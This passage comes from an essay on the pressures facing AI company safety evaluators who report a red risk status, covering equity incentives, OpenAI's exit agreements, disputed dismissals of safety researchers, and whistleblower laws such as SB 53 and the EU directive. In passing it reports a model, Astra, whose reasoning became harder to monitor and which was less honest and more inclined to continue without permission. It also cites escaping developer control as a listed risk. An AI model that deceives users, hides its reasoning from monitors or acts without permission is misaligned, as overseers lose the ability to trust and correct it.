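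Suppose the evaluator earns $300,000 a year. She joined two years ago with a promise of shares then worth $1.6 million, vesting evenly over four years, so she has received half of them. If the company dismissed her, she would find a job at the same salary after six months, with $400,000 a year in her new employer's shares.

| Her loss over the next two years | Share price unchanged since she joined | Share price tripled |
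|---|---|---|
| A delay that lowers the share price by 1 per cent | $16,000 | $48,000 |
| Dismissal | $350,000 | $1.95 million |
| Dismissal and loss of her vested shares | $1.15 million | $4.35 million |

Dismissal costs her much more if the company's share price has risen. If the price has not changed, she loses six months' salary ($150,000) and six months of vesting ($200,000). If it has tripled, her unvested shares are worth $2.4 million. Her new employer would give her only $600,000 in shares over the remaining 18 months, so she would lose $1.8 million in equity as well as the salary.

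A three-week delay would cost her little by comparison, and would probably lower the share price by less than 1 per cent. But even a small chance of dismissal matters. In the earlier calculation, reporting red cost her $100,000 in bonus and career prospects. If it also carried a 5 per cent chance of dismissal, and the share price had tripled, her expected cost would rise by $97,500. An AI company could therefore discourage its evaluators from reporting red without dismissing many of them.

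Six months of guaranteed salary after a dismissal would replace $150,000 of the $1.95 million. To protect her properly, the company would also have to let her shares keep vesting. OpenAI has already made a smaller change for new staff. Companies often make new employees wait before their first shares vest, and the Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had ended this waiting period. One aim was to let new staff take risks without fear of losing their jobs before they received any shares.

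Equity could also influence the evaluator's judgement itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI* that the majority's opinion and employees' incentives shape what counts as a reasonable view inside an AI company. He was therefore not surprised that companies concluded that their winning the race would be good for humanity. Bénabou's model of groupthink predicts a similar effect. An evaluator whose shares have tripled may sincerely find the case for amber more convincing than an outsider would.

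### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI's documents allowed the company to take away departing employees' vested equity, the loss listed in the last row of the table. That month, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

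Kokotajlo had refused to sign. According to the New York Times, he expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, or 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad powers over vested equity. The signature shows that the provision had reached the company's top leadership, but it does not prove that he knew about it, because chief executives sign many papers they have not read closely.

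OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promises not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual. OpenAI could also put pressure on critics by restricting share sales, since shares are of little use to someone who cannot sell them. In June 2024 CNBC reported that in past sales OpenAI had set lower limits on how much former employees could sell than on current ones, and that it would now treat both groups equally.

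Anthropic had a milder version of the problem. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged in July 2024 that some of the company's severance agreements had included promises not to criticise it. He said Anthropic had never tied these promises to vested equity and would not enforce them against people with safety concerns.

The provision could have silenced people even if, as OpenAI says, the company never took anyone's equity, because those who stayed quiet would have kept their shares. It applied to departing employees, but it also mattered to evaluators who stayed. If managers ignore a red status, an evaluator's last resort is to resign and explain why, and under the old agreement she might have had to give up most of her savings to do so.

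### The right-to-warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counted 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and reported their complaint that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. The letter, which VentureBeat reprinted in full, asked AI companies to commit to four things:

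- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity;
- to provide an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to support open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The anonymous channel would most directly help an evaluator with a red status to report, because it would take her finding past the managers who might soften it. It is less useful when only three people know about the finding, since her managers could easily guess who sent it. The first and last commitments mainly protect people who have already given up on ordinary reporting.

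Platformer criticised the signatories for calling OpenAI reckless while giving few details. The complaint is reasonable, but people who say confidentiality agreements prevent them from speaking can hardly publish the details those agreements cover.

The list of signatures is some evidence of fear. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, while five of the seven former employees gave their names. The numbers are small, and current employees might also have wanted to avoid awkwardness with colleagues. OpenAI had just promised not to touch vested equity, so fear of losing it probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but a current employee could still lose her job and her unvested shares.

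### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the breach. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

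A week later, they published their side of the story. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group, the two bodies that are supposed to hear about a red status before a launch, as well as its Mission Advisory Council. Their letter and the posts quoted by NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describe three different conversations:

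| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | He was following the company's policies as they then stood |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details and never shared company secrets |
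| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext. In a post quoted by ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he said OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests.

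OpenAI rejected this, saying that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." In the memo, the leader also strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping outside auditors inside the company and setting clear rules for working with them. Forlini noted that OpenAI did not disclose the specific violations.

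Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting, says OpenAI began looking for a leak after a September article about the design of Astra. The design reportedly made the model's reasoning harder for people to see. In meetings that month, OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The team suspected them of giving design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. The three deny having been the article's source and say the article harmed their efforts to get companies to agree limits on models whose reasoning nobody can monitor.

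OpenAI had good reason to worry about leaks. According to Free Press Journal, the dismissals came weeks after an OpenAI engineer was arrested for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. The Signal chats are harder to interpret. They were set to delete messages automatically, which someone leaking secrets would do, but so would many people who care about privacy. Once the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers may be able to show whether there was a leak.

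The two accounts overlap more than the public argument suggests. Contact with outsiders was an issue for both Korbak and Balesni, but they disagree with OpenAI about whether it was authorised and whether it included secrets. The limits on such contact may have been unclear. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, a safety organisation whose researchers OpenAI had allowed to examine internal records of the breach alongside METR. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was still developing its policies for that investigation while they worked on it. OpenAI insists its policies were clear. Publishing the rules as they stood in August would do much to settle that point.

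None of the three has said that OpenAI dismissed them for reporting a red status that delayed a launch, so the case is better evidence about the risks of working with outside evaluators than about those of ordinary red reporting. But Korbak's work did produce unwelcome findings. He had helped identify why the written reasoning of models like Astra had become harder to monitor.

### Earlier dismissals

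In April 2024, OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* linked the dismissals to an internal power struggle. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he also said HR had earlier given him an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. According to the same account, the company questioned him before his dismissal about his views on safety and his team's loyalty.

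If Aschenbrenner's account of the memo is right, the memo is more relevant to red reporting than the alleged leak, because the board is where a serious warning is supposed to go. The account is his own, and thezvi, a blogger, plainly takes his side.

Ryan Beiermeister's case is closer to a dispute over a product launch. As a safety executive at OpenAI, she opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by Tech Brew, reported that OpenAI fired her in January 2026 for alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. The timing suggests a possible link but doesn't show why OpenAI fired her. The allegation could be a false pretext for removing someone who opposed the launch, or it could be true and justify her dismissal regardless of her views on the product.

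In each of these cases, OpenAI gave a reason unrelated to safety and the employee disputed it. Several similar cases look more suspicious than one, but safety researchers handle secrets and talk to outsiders more than most staff do, so they would face more accusations of leaking even at a company that never retaliated. It would be fairer to compare job losses among safety staff who raised serious concerns with job losses among equally senior colleagues who did not.

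### Questions from Congress

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They set a deadline of 13 November. Any reply from OpenAI or lawsuit by the researchers seems to have attracted little press attention.

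The letter also describes an internal warning much closer to a red status. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not keeping a proper watch on its newest models while it tested them. The executives answered that testing needed to be quick to keep releases on schedule. The lawmakers took this account from the New York Times and pointed out that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in its August reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

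On the day of the new letter, OpenAI said that its improved monitoring system, in a replay of the events, flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This supports the two employees' judgement that better monitoring was needed. If the newspaper's account is accurate, executives overruled an honest and correct warning because of a deadline. What has happened to those two employees since would be better evidence of how much reporting red harms the people who do it than the three disputed dismissals are.

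### Why colleagues may fall silent whichever account is right

A colleague at OpenAI could become more cautious even if she thinks the company is probably telling the truth about the three researchers. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that it punished them for their safety work. If it did, she believes a red report of her own would carry a one-in-ten chance of dismissal. With $1.95 million to lose, her expected cost of reporting rises by $48,750.

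Even an evaluator who fully accepts OpenAI's account knows only that people lost their jobs over sensitive information, not which conversation or document was the violation. She therefore cannot tell whether her own habits are safe, and the easiest response is to talk less to anyone outside the company. If she needs an outside biologist's opinion on a worrying score, she might do without it, and her report would be weaker without readers knowing why.

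Some of this caution is useful to OpenAI because rivals and foreign governments want its secrets. A specific explanation would deter leaks just as well, and would reassure people who had done nothing similar. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish one, since doing so could expose private information about the three or confirm details of Astra's design. But OpenAI could give dismissed employees written reasons, which Korbak says he did not receive, and let an outside reviewer examine the evidence and state whether safety concerns played any part.

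Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had already made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They could hear this from friends, but they also have a grievance against the company. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, but it did so three days before the dismissals, so the cancellation cannot show whether staff remained as willing to object afterwards.

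Changes in management may have added to the uncertainty. Axios reported in August that OpenAI's head of safety systems, its head of ethics and a former leader of its safety teams had left in recent months, and that the teams overseeing alignment for its most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation. When an evaluator's managers leave, she has to report her next red status to someone who doesn't know how often she has been right.

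### A staff letter on slowing down

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for "pacing", or slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. Korbak and colleagues wrote that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI, and credited Wang with coining the term.

A thousand signatures show that many AI company employees were willing to support a slowdown that could reduce the value of their own shares. But signing the letter was much safer than reporting red status as an evaluator. A company would find it hard to punish 394 people for the same act, and the letter asked for a change across the industry, so no one person's signature delayed a product launch. An evaluator usually reports alone, about one model that her colleagues want to release.

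The letter also can't show how widespread the concern was, because it doesn't distinguish employees who disagreed with it from those who never saw it or were afraid to sign. A survey of AI evaluators, like Boeing's survey of its delegates, would reveal more if it also reported how many people were invited and how many answered.

### Who can afford to speak

Most named critics of AI companies are former employees. Jan Leike publicly criticised OpenAI's priorities after he resigned in 2024, and the company's leaders replied that it was acceptable for safety requirements to delay releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Miles Brundage left partly because OpenAI increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. He also thought that warnings about AI sounded like hype when they came from inside the industry, Fortune (2024)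 reported. David Robinson criticised OpenAI's culture only when he resigned.

Published criticism can make AI companies look worse than they are. Suppose 20 people on a safety team of 100 think their company rushes its launches. Ten of them resign, and five of those speak to journalists. The 80 satisfied people say nothing, so the public hears five critics and no defenders. The public could hear the same five critics if 60 people were dissatisfied but most of them were too frightened to resign or speak. Published criticism is therefore weak evidence of how common a problem is.

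Departures are only slightly more informative. Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of future, highly capable AI, and that only about 16 remained in August 2024. He suspected that most who left shared his view that the company was unprepared, but he could not speak for all of them. Researchers in a booming industry can also leave because a rival offers more money.

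Personal wealth also affects whether staff can risk dismissal. An evaluator who joined early and has sold several million dollars of shares can afford to lose the job, while a colleague hired last year may have a mortgage and almost no vested shares. If newer employees are the ones running the tests, the people with the most recent evidence are the least able to publicise it, and outsiders hear mainly from long-serving staff, who know the company well but may no longer see the raw results.

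Some of Robinson's readers wanted to know how much stock departing staff had sold. That would be useful but would not settle whom to believe. Former staff who have sold everything have little to fear from the company, but they also lose nothing if their criticism is unfair. Those who still hold shares lose money if their criticism damages the company, so they are less likely to exaggerate. Kokotajlo was unusually credible by that standard, because he was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth to keep the right to speak. Few evaluators would do the same to report that a test result was 68 when the limit was 60.

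## What laws and company policies promise AI staff who report red

In the invented launch, the evaluator told her team lead that the biology result was red, he softened it in his summary, and the company released the model. Suppose that six months later she gets a poor performance review that doesn't mention the red status but cuts her bonus by $30,000 and her next share grant by $100,000. She had reported the result to her team lead as part of her job, and had not called a hotline or written to a regulator.

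Legislators usually write whistleblowing laws for a rarer situation, in which an employee discovers that the company is breaking the law and tells somebody. To use such a law, the evaluator must first show that her red status counts as a protected report. Whether the review was a penalty for it matters only if she can show this.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It forbids them from retaliating against a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition includes a safety evaluator but probably not a product engineer who notices that a filter is failing, though California's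 general whistleblower law still protects the engineer if he reports a breach of the law.

SB 53 protects information the evaluator gives to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Her team lead has authority over her, so she can tell him and doesn't have to use a special channel. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list, so the law would not protect the kind of contact that was involved in OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026.

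What she told him is a bigger obstacle. She needs reasonable cause to believe that her information shows a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", or that the company has violated SB 53's rules on safety frameworks and public reporting. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

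She could argue that she is protected, because a model that gives a novice expert advice on laboratory work may well meet that definition, and she needs only a reasonable belief. But the company's lawyers would point out that a score of 68 against a company limit of 60 does not establish a danger that large. Other genuine reds would fall outside the definition. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest with users and more inclined to continue without permission. Unless the researchers also saw how the model could cause mass casualties or enormous damage, this part of SB 53 would not have covered their warnings.

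She can instead report a violation, but her protection then depends on how the company has written its own rules. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the framework forbids shipping a model that scores above 60 without a tested filter, shipping one breaks the law, and an employee who reports this has clear protection. If the framework promises only a holistic judgement of the evidence, far fewer decisions would violate it. A company can therefore weaken its staff's legal position by writing vaguer rules, whether or not it means to.

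The timing is also a problem, because the law refers to a developer that "has violated" its duties. She reported red nine days before the launch, so her report was at most a warning about a future violation. She would be in a stronger legal position if she reported again after the release, but few employees would think to do that.

There is also some doubt about whether SB 53 protects reports that employees make as part of their job. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, expressly protects disclosures whether or not they are part of the employee's duties, but SB 53 lacks that wording. A court would probably still protect the employee, because SB 53 covers the people whose job is to find such dangers and directs courts to read it liberally. But a company could argue that these reports are not protected.

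SB 53 doesn't forbid the team lead from softening her summary, but it does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. If the softened version ended up in that summary, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The company would respond that it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds, which is a complete defence. A summary would be hard to challenge if every sentence in it was true and the manager who wrote it believed what it said.

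### An anonymous channel with a quarterly deadline

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. An employee needs only a good-faith belief that her information indicates a catastrophic danger or a violation. The company must update her every month on its investigation and its response, which could help with evaluators who stay silent because they expect nothing to change.

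The company must share these reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone a report accuses. For the invented evaluator, this is the most valuable provision in the law, because it takes her finding to people above her managers. But if the directors receive reports every 91 days, there is only about a 10 per cent chance that they will receive them in the nine days before a launch. A company may share reports sooner, and should for a red status, but the law does not require it to.

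SB 53 also requires the company to share "the disclosures and responses" themselves with its directors. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a guide for employers by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the duty as sharing summaries of them. If an employee made a disclosure because her managers had softened her original report, a company that followed the guide could send its directors a softened version of the disclosure as well. The Commonwealth Bank's audit committee also relied on summaries.

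In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticized the law overall but credited it with protecting internal reporting and making companies tell employees about their rights. Developers must post a notice of those rights at work or send one to each covered employee every year.

It is too early to say whether anyone uses these rights. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. It will not cover reports that stay inside a company, so the public will still not know how many evaluators used the internal channel or what happened to them.

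### New York's law and the federal bill

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would not protect an employee who reports red. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the bill protected whistleblowers when it was introduced, but legislators removed those protections in an amendment. The law firm Davis Polk lists the missing protections among the main differences from California's law. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, but that rule concerns incidents, and a red status before launch is an attempt to prevent one.

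An evaluator in New York is still covered by the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law. It protects employees who tell a supervisor about a practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not reporting is part of their job. It has no threshold of 50 casualties, and it arguably protects an ordinary red report better than SB 53 does.

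Congress has not passed an equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee the same day, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Bill Sponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) showed no further action a year later. More than 20 public interest organisations had urged Congress to pass the bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*. If it does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Jay Obernolte, the main sponsor of the House version, has also drafted a much broader bill. Section 113 of his office's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) deals with retaliation against AI whistleblowers, but the bill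 is a discussion draft that he has not formally introduced.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) compared Grassley's bill with the best whistleblower laws elsewhere. They want Congress to pass the bill and think it already does most of what such a law should. It covers contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and it protects people who report to a supervisor or to a colleague with authority to investigate. These provisions suit the evaluator well.

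The bill's wording could undo this, because it protects reports about a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues object that the employee would have to prove both the danger and the poor response, which no comparable federal law requires, and that the company could defend itself by pointing to any response. The wording is even worse for ordinary red reporting. When the evaluator told her team lead about the score of 68, the company had not yet had a chance to respond. It later repeated the test, added monitoring and promised a study by biologists. She thought this was not enough, but a court would have to decide whether it was "appropriate", and no federal whistleblower case has settled what that means.

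The bill also covers only violations of federal law. A company that broke its own published framework would violate California law, and the federal bill would not protect an employee who reported that.

People who work for outside evaluation organisations would probably get no protection either. They often test a model under an agreement between their employer and the AI company, so the AI company neither employs nor hires them. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to an unreleased system under a written agreement. As a warning, they cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protected people who reported fraud at listed companies. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary, and Congress later had to amend the law.

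### The European Union

Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered people who report breaches of the EU AI Act. Each member state has written the directive into its own law, so details vary. The directive is likely to help an evaluator who works in Dublin or Paris, but not one in San Francisco. British law applies in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters.

The directive protects workers who have reasonable grounds to believe they are reporting a breach of law, including one that is likely but has not happened yet. This avoids the timing problem in SB 53. A red status is not by itself a breach of law. But the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the serious risks of their most capable models, so an evaluator who reported that her company was about to release such a model with an untested filter would have a reasonable case.

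The route she used is more likely to be a problem. The directive focuses on reports made to the authorities or through designated channels, which every company with at least 50 workers must have. In some countries, a test result sent to a team lead might not count as a report. To be safe, she would have to send it again through the designated channel, which her managers would probably see as an escalation. The company would then have seven days to acknowledge the report and up to three months to tell her what it had done.

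If her report counts, the directive fits her case well, because it lists a negative performance assessment among the forms of retaliation it forbids. SB 53 does not define retaliation, and California courts generally require a material effect on the employee's working conditions. Her review cost her $130,000, so it would probably pass that test. It would be harder to show a material effect from a poor review that cost her nothing this year but kept her off the next promotion list.

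In July 2025 the EU also published a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. Under the code's safety and security chapter, companies are to assign clear responsibility for serious risks, give the responsible staff enough money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

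Of all these texts, the code comes closest to addressing the pressures on the evaluator. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include letting staff challenge decisions about risk, and giving those who assess risk enough independence and the right incentives to judge it without bias. It also lists anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns. Boeing gave its delegates a similar survey. A company that followed the passage on incentives could hardly let a manager whose bonus depends on a launch write an evaluator's performance review.

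But these are examples of a good culture, and the company chooses among them. The example about retaliation does mention negative evaluations, but it refers to workers who publish information or give it to the authorities, and the evaluator had told only her team lead. The code gives her no right to sue, so how much it helps her depends on the company's goodwill and on how closely the European Commission scrutinizes the company.

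### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, "empower" an internal team to check that the monitoring works, engage an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and name an independent board committee to receive reports from the other three layers.

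The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published these, as listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
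| Put minimum internal standards for those controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The four layers and five deadlines include no protection for the people on these teams, such as rules on retaliation or on who sets their pay, writes their reviews or may dismiss them. The word "empower" could be read to include all of these protections or none. Under the accord, AI companies will also choose and pay their own auditors, as the Gujarat factories did before the reform.

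The board committee is more promising. If it receives reports directly from the team that checks the controls, a warning passes through fewer managers. In the invented launch, though, the team lead himself softened the finding, and he would probably also write the team's report.

The companies' voluntary promise of outside audits is an advance of sorts. A California working group on AI policy had recommended third-party audits, but according to MultiState, neither California nor New York kept them as a requirement in its final law. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcement, and President Trump described the accord as morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling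 the companies to "police yourselves".

So the evaluator with a poor review could not rely on the accord. The companies will write the minimum standards due in January and could still include a rule that protects her, but the published description refers to standards for technical controls, which suggests that they will not.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets any employee use that policy to report a possible violation of the framework, or a problem with how the company carries it out, and commits OpenAI to tracking and investigating such reports. OpenAI also promised that employees could ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, except where the information is too sensitive. This promise is unusually useful because the invented evaluator could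 have asked for the committee's recommendation, compared it with her own page, and found that her view about delaying the launch was missing. She would still have had to think of asking, probably within a couple of days.

Anthropic wrote similar promises into its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in October 2024. Staff could anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer about possible breaches, and the company would protect them from retaliation. A report about the officer's conduct would go to one or more directors. Anthropic also promised not to use agreements that stopped people from publicly raising safety concerns. It has revised the policy repeatedly since, so an evaluator would need to check which promises the current version contains. Anthropic now sends colleagues' comments to the board with the risk report, which gives a dissenting evaluator a way to reach directors without accusing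 anyone of a breach.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* mainly covers capability levels and safeguards. For protection, DeepMind's staff depend more on the code of conduct of its parent company, Alphabet, which forbids retaliation against people who report possible violations of the code, company policy or the law. Meta's code has a comparable rule. These codes were designed for matters such as bribery and harassment, but an employee who reports red is not accusing anyone of a violation. If she says "the filter is untested", she has not obviously reported misconduct, and a manager who marks her down for being difficult may not think he has broken a rule.

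A company normally investigates breaches of its own policy, decides what to do about them and can rewrite the policy afterwards. A large developer could strengthen a ban on retaliation by putting it in the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish and follow. If the developer then broke the ban, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million, a risk it wouldn't run if the ban were only in a staff handbook. The money would go to the state, not the evaluator, but she could report the breach as a violation of the law.

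### Proving that the review was a penalty

Even if a court accepts that the evaluator's red status was a protected report, she still has to show that it was connected to the review.

| Text | What she must show | What the company must then show | What she could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Her report probably contributed to the review | Clear and convincing evidence that the review would have been the same anyway | A court order and legal fees, plus remedies under other laws |
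| New York's general law | She got the review because of her report | No special burden | Lost pay, legal fees and, in serious cases, punitive damages |
| EU directive | She reported a breach and then suffered harm | Proper grounds for the review | Compensation under national law |
| Federal bill, if passed | Her report contributed to the review | It would have acted the same way anyway | Double back pay with interest, and compensation |
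| RAISE Act and the accord | – | – | Nothing |
| Company policies | Whatever the company's investigators require | Nothing fixed | Whatever the company decides |

Only the EU directive presumes that her report led to the bad review. Under SB 53, she has to produce some evidence that it did, although the report need not have been the main reason. Good earlier reviews would help, as would a message in which her manager complained about the delay she had wanted. If he simply wrote that she "needs to improve her judgement of priorities", her only evidence might be that the review came after the report.

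Gitau and colleagues propose that courts should presume retaliation when a penalty follows within 90 days of a report. This would help someone who was dismissed a week after reporting red, but not an evaluator who was penalized in a performance review six months later. If red reports are spread evenly over the year, about half would come more than 90 days before the next review at a company that reviews staff every six months, and about three-quarters would at one with yearly reviews. Penalties in those reviews would fall outside the presumption even if no manager had delayed them on purpose. To cover them, the presumption would have to last until the first review after the report.

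If she wins, she may recover less than she lost. The federal bill does not mention equity, and Gitau and colleagues warn that courts have not settled whether employees can recover unvested shares. If they can't, doubling her lost bonus gives her $60,000 for a loss of $130,000, unless the court adds compensation for the shares. The shortfall would be larger if she were dismissed. In the earlier example where the share price had tripled, the evaluator lost $150,000 in salary and $1.8 million in shares. Double back pay on the salary alone would be $300,000, or about 15 per cent of her total loss.

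She also has to discount these amounts by her chance of winning. If that chance is one in four, the $60,000 is worth $15,000 to her when she decides whether to report red, and the expected cost of the review falls only from $130,000 to $115,000. If the law also doubled the shares, which would require adding a few words about equity to the bill, the cost would fall to $65,000.

Under SB 53, but not the federal bill, a court can order a company to stop acting against an employee while the case continues, if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether the company's action would frighten other employees. Such an order might let someone facing dismissal keep her job and go on receiving shares in the meantime, but it is less useful against a bad review already in her file.

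None of these remedies would cost a large AI company much. The $1 million penalties in SB 53 are for breaking its rules on publication, reporting and frameworks, not for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues want federal fines of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. Johnson, Schwab and Koval found that protections improved workplace safety only when the penalties were strong enough, which supports the case for larger fines, though no one knows what the right figure is.

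All of these calculations leave out some pressures. For example, an evaluator on a work visa may have to leave the country if she loses her job. Gitau and colleagues note that the federal bill does not prohibit an employer from using her immigration status against her.

### The case for confidentiality and for letting managers decide

AI companies have good reasons to limit whom an evaluator may tell. A thorough red report on biology describes which dangerous questions the model answers well and how people might get around the filter, so publishing it could help an attacker. Rivals and foreign governments would also like to see it. California's legislators evidently accepted these reasons, since SB 53 lets companies black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, security and public safety, and keeps employees' reports to the attorney general out of public records.

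This argument supports rules about where a warning may go. It doesn't justify keeping a warning from the company's own directors or from a regulator who can guard a secret, and SB 53 already forbids contracts that stop covered employees from telling officials about the dangers it covers. Whether to protect employees who go public is a harder question. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to protect them when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when serious danger is imminent. The EU directive already allows public disclosure in some such cases. But evaluators are sometimes wrong, and nobody can withdraw a published method for defeating a safeguard. Protecting disclosure of the danger but not of the technical details would answer much of this objection, although the two can be hard to separate.

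Managers also need to be able to criticise evaluators who do poor work, including those who have reported red. SB 53 allows this, since a company can still discipline an employee for unrelated reasons if it can prove them. Protecting managers' ability to do this is harder under the stronger proposals. Whistleblowing laws are based on the assumption that protected reports are rare, but an evaluator might report red every few months. If she did so once a quarter, a 90-day presumption of retaliation would cover her almost all the time, and the company would have to justify every unfavourable decision about her. That might be fair when the decisions come from people whose launch she delayed. But at a company with 200 evaluators, it would also mean a lot of paperwork, and might make the company reluctant to hire evaluators at all.

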